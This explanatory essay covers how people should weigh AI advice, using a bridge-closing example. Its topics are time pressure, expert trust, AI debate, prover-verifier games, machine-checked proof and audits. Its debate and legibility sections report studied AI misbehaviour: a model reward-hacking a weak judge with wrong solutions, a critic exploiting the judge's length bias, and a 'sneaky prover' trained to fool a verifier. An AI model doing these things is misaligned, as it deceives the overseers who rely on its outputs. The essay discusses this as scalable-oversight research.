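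Testing items one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose two hidden readings each multiply the odds of a fault by 1.6. Either one alone would raise the chance from 10% to about 15%, below the threshold of 1/6, so each would have a value of zero and a system that tested them separately would show neither. Together they raise the chance to 22%, and she should close the bridge. Checking every combination avoids this, but the number of combinations grows quickly, so Horvitz and Barry suggest evaluating groups of related data instead.

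### What a real user would do

The calculation so far assumes that the engineer draws the right conclusion from whatever she sees. Horvitz and Barry's third measure, the expected value of displayed information, replaces this assumption with the probability that a real user would take each action. Suppose a newly trained engineer who sees the strain trend would close the bridge only half the time. Showing it is then worth 14 units, or 4 after subtracting 10 for the delay. If she would close the bridge less than about 36% of the time, showing her the trend would do more harm than good.

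To predict what trainees would believe, expert trainers started with a model of how an expert reasons about the engines and removed the distinctions that trainees don't yet make. This took a lot of work. Horvitz and Barry thought the simpler measure suited live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and that the version with a user model was more promising for training.

People in a hurry may not read what the display shows them. *Testing the effectiveness of icons for supporting distributed team decision making* describes a simulated military task in which one icon showed people that they had received information. The icon helped them make accurate decisions only when time pressure was low. As the pressure rose, people with this icon became more likely to decide before reading the most important information.

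### Trusting the system that chooses

All these values depend on the system's model of the bridge. Suppose the model wrongly attributes the rising strain to a broken gauge and leaves its estimate at 10%. The trend then appears to have no value, so the display omits it, and the engineer never sees the item that could have exposed the mistake. She can't use the remaining items as an independent check on the model, because the system used that model to choose them.

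One of Horvitz and Barry's suggestions would make this problem worse. They say a display could show the smallest set of evidence that leads to the action the system ranks highest. This would be quick to read but give the engineer little reason to disagree. They also suggest keeping all the data on the screen and using colour to highlight the most important items, which seems safer. They tried this in a prototype of the next version of Vista. They wanted future systems to estimate how reliable their own conclusions are and detect when a person probably understands the situation better. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but give no figures on whether it improved decisions.

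Highlighting can still lead people to look in the wrong place. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search a room of 48 objects for one they had just seen. Some wore headsets that showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map of its location or a picture of it. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture. But in one group, the headset indicated the wrong object 17% of the time, and people were more likely to follow the most effective cue blindly.

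### Describing a problem or giving a command

Pilots flying in icy conditions may have only seconds to act on an aid's advice. In October 1994, ice caused an American Eagle airliner to roll out of control near Roselawn, Indiana. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, point out that the flight recorder stored 96 kinds of measurement, but none of these was available in time to help the crew. Their project surveyed 386 regional airline pilots, and 93% said they mainly detected ice by looking for it. However, pilots can't see some surfaces, such as the tail.

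Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two ways of helping pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. A status display showed where the ice was, and a command display told the pilot how to respond. Nine commercial pilots used each display, and another nine used neither. Each of the 27 pilots flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, with ice on the wing in eight, on the tail in eight, and no ice in four. The displays were right 70% of the time.

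A status display gives the system's conclusion, such as "ice on the tail", rather than the evidence for it. But the pilot still chooses the response, and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with ice there.

Pilots did better with either display than without one when its information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm when it came as a command, and also when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Pooling results for the two displays, Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without a display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

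If these rates applied to all the approaches, pilots using a display that was right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of approaches, more often than with no display. The display would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no display. These estimates are rough, because each group had only nine pilots and people might follow a more reliable display more readily.

Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, allow that commands may be better than status displays when a pilot must respond immediately, for example to a stall, even if some of the commands are wrong. They favour status displays when a wrong action would be very harmful or there is more time to decide. Commands also become more attractive as they become more reliable, just as good enough verdicts did in the comparison with evidence displays. Sarter and Schroeder's conclusion that status displays may be preferable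 in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable therefore seems too strict.

### AI advice under time pressure

In more recent experiments, time pressure often made people more likely to follow bad advice, but it also made people without advice perform worse. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked 316 people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules. The best medicine scored one point, and an acceptable but inferior one scored half a point. Some people saw an AI's recommendation and a short explanation from the start, and others saw them only after giving a first answer. The AI alone would have scored 70%.

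Everyone had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Half also saw a clock counting down the 20 minutes and a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien.

| | No AI | AI advice from the start | AI advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without timers | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Score with timers | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per alien without timers | 86 | 76 | 79 |
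| Seconds per alien with timers | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Bad advice followed without timers | – | 41% | 36% |
| Bad advice followed with timers | – | 59% | 44% |

With timers, people who saw the AI's advice from the start followed more of the bad advice, which includes recommendations of inferior medicines as well as wrong ones. But they were also the fastest, and they scored about as well as people who answered before seeing the advice. Dividing the scores by the times gives about 1.1 points a minute for advice from the start, 0.8 for advice after a first answer and 0.7 for no AI.

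The better method therefore depends on whether other cases are waiting. In a crowded emergency room, saving 14 seconds per patient could help the next patient. The engineer has only one bridge to decide about, so she would lose very little by taking a few extra seconds to form her own view first.

A fourth group saw a random mix of the three kinds of help. On hard puzzles with timers, the people in this group who tended to over-rely on the AI scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when the advice came first. This analysis was exploratory, but people who over-relied in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too, so a system might be able to identify them and ask only them to answer first.

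Rushing can also become a habit. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once people had worked with the timers, they kept working fast in the blocks without them. If this happens at work, giving staff more time for an important case may not be enough to slow them down.

Time pressure can also make individual mistakes larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a ten-second limit each. Without AI, the time limit increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the error was 11.7 points without the limit and 12.2 with it. Everyone used the AI in the second round,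 so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice changed a correct judgement about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a DNA test. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, with and without the time limit. But the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. People also moved slightly further towards the AI's figure when they were short of time. The difference in error size comes from only 38 cases, so it could be due to chance.

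According to *Offloading Score* (2026), there is robust evidence that time pressure makes people depend more on outside tools. But Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on automation less when time was short. The timing of the advice may explain some of the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study in which people answered first, then saw an AI's advice. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less. Perhaps people in a hurry keep the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's or their own. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, reports that having enough time after seeing AI advice makes people less likely to follow it blindly.

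More time may also lead people to reject good advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were more likely to keep their own correct answers, but also to reject the AI's correct ones. The study did not control how long they took, so harder cases or doubts about the AI may explain both results.

To judge the harm from hurried use of AI, we have to compare it with how well people decide without AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians took a median of 106 seconds on each written case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI advice, they chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. The researchers picked complex cases, so physicians probably do better with typical patients.

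### Checking in advance

The road authority could have done some of the checks that the engineer has no time for tonight months earlier. It could have tested the system's calibration on old records of bridges whose condition it now knows. It could also have asked engineers to decide some of these cases from the system's selected display and others from the full records. If the selected display had led to worse decisions, the authority would have known not to depend on it in an emergency. The US medical regulator also considers time pressure when it assesses software, as a later section explains.

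The authority could turn the results into a procedure. For example, it might tell engineers to close the bridge whenever gauge 7 is above its normal range and rising, and nobody has inspected the main joint in the past month. The engineer would then need to check only the reading, the trend and the inspection date. The rule for when a check is worth doing also favours this approach, because the authority does the testing once and can use the procedure on many nights.

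But a procedure or a trained response can fail in a situation its designers didn't anticipate. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study for NASA that recreated the Roselawn accident in a simulator. Fewer than half of the 40 newly hired airline pilots regained control. The pilots seemed to respond as they had been trained to for a steep bank and an ordinary stall, but a roll caused by ice required different actions.

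Rehearsals should cover unusual faults, including some the AI gets wrong. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, wrong information hurt pilots' performance most when the icing was unfamiliar. Practice might reduce that harm, though the experiment didn't test this. Rehearsals could also show which engineers tend to follow bad advice, since the tendency seems fairly stable, at least within a session.

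The threshold for sounding an alarm should also be set in advance. If the alarm sounds only when the chance of a fault reaches 1/6, the engineer should already be closing the bridge. A lower threshold gives her time to look at the evidence, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose the system checks a sound bridge every ten minutes for 12 hours, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a night is about 52%, and she may soon stop responding to alarms.

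Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce that chance to under 1% but add a ten-minute delay. A broken gauge would also probably give the same wrong reading twice, so it would be better to require agreement from another gauge.

The engineer can also gain time by first taking a step she can reverse. In the earlier example, showing her the strain trend was not worthwhile if traffic crossing while she read it meant a loss of 30 units. Suppose she stops the traffic while she reads, losing 3 units instead. Showing her a trend that raises the chance of a fault to 40% is then worth 28 − 3 = 25 units. Stopping the traffic to read the trend would be worthwhile even if nobody knew what it showed, because the value of seeing it, estimated before anyone looked, was 5.6 units, which is more than the 3 units lost.

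The authority could agree in advance who may stop the traffic, for how long, and what has to happen before the bridge reopens. It should also check that the first step is reversible. Stopping the shuttle's engine could have taken away the crew's chance to re-enter the atmosphere, even though it might have looked like a cautious way to gain time.

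## Trusting what one cannot check oneself

Suppose two AI systems report on the bridge tonight. One puts the chance of a dangerous fault at 5%, the other at 40%. Each supports its figure with two pages on how steel cracks in the cold, which the engineer can't assess because she isn't a metallurgist. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem, in which someone who can't judge a question has to choose between advisers who claim they can.

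She can decide without settling which system is right. If she gives the pessimistic system a weight of w and the optimistic one 1 − w, her own estimate is 40w + 5(1 − w) percent, which exceeds the threshold of 1/6 when w is above 1/3. So she should close the bridge unless she has grounds to trust the optimistic system more than twice as much as the other. It is hard to find such grounds without learning metallurgy.

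### When relying on others is rational

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that people can rationally believe things they have no evidence for. If one person has evidence for a claim, and another has good reason to think so, the second has good reason to believe the claim too. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to others.

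On this view, a layperson can raise objections but should let the expert judge their merit. Hardwig allows an exception when there is reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

The case for deferring is weaker with AI. Hardwig points out that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, but a chatbot can state a claim that nobody has evidence for, as Copilot did with the West Midlands football match. His advice to defer also doesn't help when the best experts disagree. He says laypeople should then suspend belief or, if they can't, choose on an admittedly nonrational basis. The engineer can't avoid deciding, because she would be choosing to leave the bridge open.

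### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001) was a little more hopeful in *Experts*, and listed five things a novice could use to compare two experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little chance of settling the issue themselves, but criticizes Goldman's alternative of judging the experts. All five kinds of evidence change when the expert is an AI.

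Novices can seldom check an expert's **arguments** directly, because many of the premises are claims that only experts can assess. But they can notice when one expert rebuts every objection and the other never manages to, which Goldman thinks is some sign of greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give without knowing more. A language model replies quickly and smoothly to everything, and can nearly always produce something that looks like a rebuttal. Its arguments therefore mostly show how convincing it is, except where the engineer can check a premise.

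**Agreement** is worth something only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a system reports a fault on 80% of faulty bridges and 10% of sound ones. Its report multiplies the odds of a fault by 8, which raises a 10% chance to 47%. A second system then agrees. The odds change by a further factor of:

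P(second agrees | first reports a fault, bridge faulty) ÷ P(second agrees | first reports a fault, bridge sound)

If the second system agrees 90% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the factor is 1 and the chance stays at 47%. If it agrees 90% of the time when the first is right but only 30% when the first is wrong, the factor is 3 and the chance rises to 73%. Goldman compares the first kind of agreement to that of a guru's followers, whose numbers add no support to the guru's opinion. Ten copies of one model agree in much the same way, and models from different companies also share many errors, so their agreement can be weak evidence of reliability.

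Credentials such as degrees summarize what other experts think of a person. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a test score or a regulator's approval, and how far it can be trusted depends on who did the scoring. A ranking based on which answers users preferred measures how convincing the answers are, while a score on questions with known answers measures reliability, but only on similar questions. A person who passes an engineering exam has usually also learned a lot that wasn't on it, but this is less safe to assume of a model.

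Goldman shows how much **interests** matter by citing a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI's advice can also reflect the interests of its developer, which chose what to reward in training, and of the company that deployed it, which may have told it what to promote. Users can rarely see those rewards or instructions. Finding a bias is a good reason to give less weight to how convincing an adviser sounds, but it doesn't make a competing adviser right.

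**Track records** may be the novice's best evidence, in Goldman's view, and they are the only one of the five kinds that measures reliability directly. They work because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people can predict an eclipse, but everyone in the right place can see whether it happens. Similarly, although the engineer can't judge a report about hidden corrosion, she can read what workers found when they opened the joint a year later. But Goldman admits that novices often can't get the record in time; a juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look one up.

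### Letting AIs argue with each other

If the engineer can't check either report, perhaps the systems could check each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

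Researchers usually compare debate with a lone adviser who argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone reviewing a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as that judge. In earlier experiments with a lone human adviser, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

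Early results were promising when the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested people on questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had the text, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. People were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the story scored 89% on such questions.

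Some of this gain probably came from the quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), AI judges did better with a debate than with a lone adviser on all nine tasks. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was only slightly better than the judge answering alone, or no better. The lone adviser was also easy to beat, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. When it could choose which answer to argue for, judges believed it as readily when it chose the wrong one as when it chose the right one. In debates, they followed wrong choices less often.

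Later studies with people have had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time, and let them discuss each one with it. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments didn't make people more accurate overall, but it did help when GPT-4 was wrong. That is better than the result of the DeepMind study, where people who saw two opposing AI outputs were the least accurate. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

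In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people had a single adviser instead of a debate, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people with mistaken beliefs, so choosing at random after the debate would have raised the share to about 50%. Small groups that voted after the debate, with more confident people's votes counting for more, were right more often, 65.3% of the time.

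AI judges in the same study didn't benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They had one AI propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, another agree or disagree with it, and a weaker AI judge whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when there was a critic. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Further rounds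 of rebuttal after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

A critique helps the engineer most when it turns a question she can't judge into one she can. For example, the pessimistic system might point out that the optimistic one used strength figures for the wrong grade of steel, and cite the page of the construction records that gives the right grade, which she can read herself. If the dispute instead depends on how fast cracks grow in the cold, she again has to choose the argument that sounds better.

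### When a more persuasive debater helps

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. To increase persuasiveness, the researchers had a model write several arguments and used the one that another model predicted a judge would prefer. In debates, this helped both sides, but it helped the side with the right answer more, presumably because the story contained more genuine quotations in its favour. Lone advisers had no opponent to object to their arguments, and those defending wrong answers gained the most.

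The same thing can happen in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems, using the verdict of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against the solutions, the judge stayed about as accurate as at the start. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. The two-point gain is small, but it probably matters more that the accuracy lasted, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

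But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. So an opponent protects the judge only if winning depends mostly on who is right. If judges favour length, confidence or familiar-sounding claims, making debaters more persuasive may only make them better at exploiting that preference.

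### Training for answers a weaker checker can follow

A developer can train an AI to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding a critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary by training a model on school maths problems and rewarding only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

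The researchers then set up a game with three roles:

| Role | Reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful prover | For solutions that are right and that the verifier accepts |
| Sneaky prover | For solutions that are wrong and that the verifier accepts |
| Verifier, a much smaller model | For telling right solutions from wrong ones |

One large model played both provers, with different instructions. Training alternated between the verifier and the provers. Each time the sneaky prover found tricks that fooled the verifier, the next verifier trained on them, so the provers had to find something else it would accept. Ideally this ends with a verifier that accepts every right solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution, whichever prover wrote it (soundness).

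Real models don't get that far, but the verifier did become harder to fool. People with 45 seconds also got better and faster at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used no human judgements. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which had become subtler. The method worked with a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover, but not with one ten times smaller or one as large as the prover.

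By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often right. But they were right less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

Whether the readable model is worth using despite its lower accuracy depends on whether someone checks its answers and what happens to the rejected ones. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 54 right answers and eight wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers are right. That is better than the 80% from trusting the unreadable model without checking, but it leaves 38 questions without an accepted answer. This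 would suit a bridge authority that can send an inspector to settle those 38, but probably not a student who has to answer every homework question by a deadline.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. The first learns only to get the right answer, and the second learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Training rewards the second model for convincing the verifier when the answer is right and penalises it for doing so when the answer is wrong. In a test with small models, the pair was right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the first model alone (57.0%), while a version of Kirchner and colleagues' method reached 22.3%. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

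Both methods need training problems with known answers. Nobody has a large set of those for questions such as whether a city should replace a bridge, and it isn't clear that a model trained to write checkable maths would also write checkable answers to such questions.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a person can sometimes trust an AI's answer completely without following the reasoning. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would take about 197 days.

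Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed by computer both the original and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later.

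Such a check tests only whether each step follows the rules, so it makes no difference how convincingly the AI explains a step. The person no longer has to trust the AI, but still has to check three other things.

One thing people still have to check is that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as written. Reading the theorem takes far less work than reading the proof, since the hypothesis fits in a few lines: apart from some known exceptions, every point where a certain function equals zero has a real part of 1/2.

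The definitions behind the statement matter just as much. Lean requires the function to have a value at every point, including at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined, so a careful statement must handle that point separately. A bad definition can make a theorem true but useless. For example, a proof might show that the bridge has no faults, but count only cracks wider than 5 mm as faults.

Finally, readers have to trust the checker. It could contain a bug, or the proof could rest on an extra assumption that someone slipped in. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses, and the part of Lean that has to be right is small enough for experts to examine. Running the proof through separately written checkers reduces the risk further, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

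Most practical decisions can't have a certificate like this, because they depend on facts about the world. A proof could show that the joint will hold if the steel is as strong as specified in the design documents and the traffic stays below a certain weight. It couldn't show that the steel is still that strong after 50 winters. Software comes closer, because a program can be described exactly. The authority could get a proof that its program never raises the barriers while the alarm is on, but the proof wouldn't cover a broken motor. The authority also couldn't use a proof to decide how much worse a collapse is than a detour. But a proof can save it from having to check the calculation, which leaves more time for the measurements.

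### Audits and track records

When nobody can verify an answer in time, people may still be able to check how reliable its source is. An audit tests a system on cases whose answers the auditor knows or can find out, and a track record collects the results of the system's real work. Both show how often the system's similar answers have been right, though they can't confirm the current one.

A record without errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that is wrong 5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 60 cases in a row right. The evidence is even weaker when faults are rare. If one bridge in ten is faulty, a sample of 60 includes only about six that test whether the system catches faults, and a system that misses 30% of faults would catch all six about 12% of the time. An auditor who cares about missed faults should therefore test the system on many more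 faulty bridges than an ordinary sample would include.

Track records also tend to leave out the worst mistakes. When a system reports a fault, workers open up the joint and find out whether it was right. Nobody checks a bridge that the system reports as sound, so a missed fault stays off the record until something breaks. The authority can correct this by inspecting a random sample of the bridges the system has cleared. These inspections also guard against an adviser that is reliable only on things the engineer can see, like the one in an earlier example that was trained to be believed.

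A system's good record can stop applying when the task changes. Suppose a system judges 98% of steel bridges correctly, but only 70% of concrete ones. An audit of 90 steel bridges and ten concrete ones would find it about 95% accurate. In a region where half the bridges are concrete, the same system would be right only 84% of the time. Separate figures for steel and concrete would have revealed the problem, but the auditor would have had to think of separating them.

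The model can also change, and an update that makes it better on average can make it worse at one particular job. Changing its instructions or the records it can search may do the same. A track record therefore applies only to one version in one set-up. Goldman suggests that people can extend some of their trust in a proven expert to those the expert has trained, but they should not extend trust from one version of a model to the next in the same way. The authority could require notice of any change and rerun a fixed set of test cases each time. It should keep those cases private, because a model that had seen the answers in training would pass without being any better at the work.

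The engineer's two systems disagree tonight, and a record of their past disagreements would help her more than a general score for either one. Suppose the authority has opened up 30 bridges for which the optimistic system estimated about a 5% chance of a fault and the pessimistic one about 40%, and found faults in nine. If neither system has changed since and this bridge is like those, the chance of a fault is about 30%, and she should close it. She can decide this without knowing which system is better at assessing steel.

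## When a person and an AI decide better together

The authority could also use a record of past disagreements between the engineer and the AI to decide which to believe when they disagree again. If the AI is nearly always right, the engineer might do best to follow it every time. They can do better than the AI alone only if she catches some of its mistakes without adding too many of her own.

Complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is a harder test than whether people improve with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, illustrate the difference with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did several tasks with equally accurate AI systems:

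| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI helped people more with the hotel reviews, where they gained 14 points, than with the birds, where they gained nine. But complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, occurred only with the birds. On the reviews, the AI would have made fewer mistakes working alone. A company that only compared its staff's results with and without AI would have wrongly judged the reviews to be the more successful collaboration.

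### Good reliance and good results

Following an AI can be the choice with the better expected result and still turn out badly, as an earlier example showed. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish strategy-graded reliance, which measures whether people made the choice with the better expected result, from outcome-graded reliance, which measures whether they followed the AI when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

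Good outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let them tell perfectly when it is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, their accuracy is:

- Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%
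- Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%

Both achieve complementarity, and neither could rely on the AI any better. Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong, and would gain far more from training or a better AI. (The sums assume that the AI is equally likely to be right on easy and hard images. If it were right only on images that Blake gets wrong, Blake would reach 60%.)

A person who knows only that the AI is usually better should always follow it, but then they will be only as accurate as the AI. To do better, they need to know something about the particular case. Experienced photographers, for example, leave a camera's exposure on automatic but override it in snow, where it often goes wrong. An engineer who inspects bridges might learn that the AI rarely reports a fault by mistake but often misses one, and check only the bridges it clears. These strategies can still fail if people misjudge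 how their own accuracy compares with the AI's.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium.

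People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone:

| Experiments | Together, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creating and choosing was statistically significant. The last two rows match the results for birds and hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. Showing people explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference on average.

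The overall loss is probably slightly closer to zero than −0.23, because picking the higher of two scores after an experiment favours whichever was lucky and so sets too high a standard for comparison. The experiments also tested a narrow range of arrangements. In more than 95% of cases, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision.

The results are similar for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read new experiments and extract their results. By October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The agents may have made errors that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A bigger problem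 is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person was adding anything.

Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. For example, an AI could search 300 photographs of a bridge for cracks while the engineer inspected the bearings, which the photographs don't show. This finding is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments in which the division was planned in advance.

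People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave people about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the result was −0.31. When they got both, it was +0.30, but that gain could be due to chance, and no study had directly compared feedback with no feedback. The authority could give the engineer practice with feedback on old cases whose outcomes it knows.

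People and AI can also decide better together when the AI's confidence is a better guide to whether it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Each 0.1 increase in AUROC, a measure of this separation, added about two percentage points to the margin by which people with AI outperformed the better of the two alone.

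### Following the AI on the wrong cases

People can follow an AI about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates mistakes in how often people follow the AI from mistakes in which cases they follow it. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's and the AI's recommendations and knows which is more likely to be right in each kind of case.

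Suppose the engineer and the AI disagree about whether each of 100 bridges is faulty, so exactly one of them is right each time:

| | AI right | Engineer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bridges with clear photographs | 45 | 5 |
| 50 bridges with blurred photographs | 15 | 35 |

Always following the AI would give 60 right answers, and always following the engineer would give 40. Following the AI when the photographs are clear and the engineer when they are blurred would give 80, the most anyone could expect. Complementarity therefore requires more than 60 right answers.

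Suppose the engineer follows the AI on 30 bridges of each kind. She gets 52 right, 28 fewer than the ideal. She follows the AI on 60 bridges when she should follow it on 50. Someone who also followed it on 60 bridges, but chose them as well as possible, would get 76 right. So over-reliance accounts for only four of her 28 lost answers, and following the AI on the wrong bridges accounts for the other 24. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. Warning her to trust the AI less would not reduce her discrimination loss, because she needs to learn that the AI struggles with blurred photographs.

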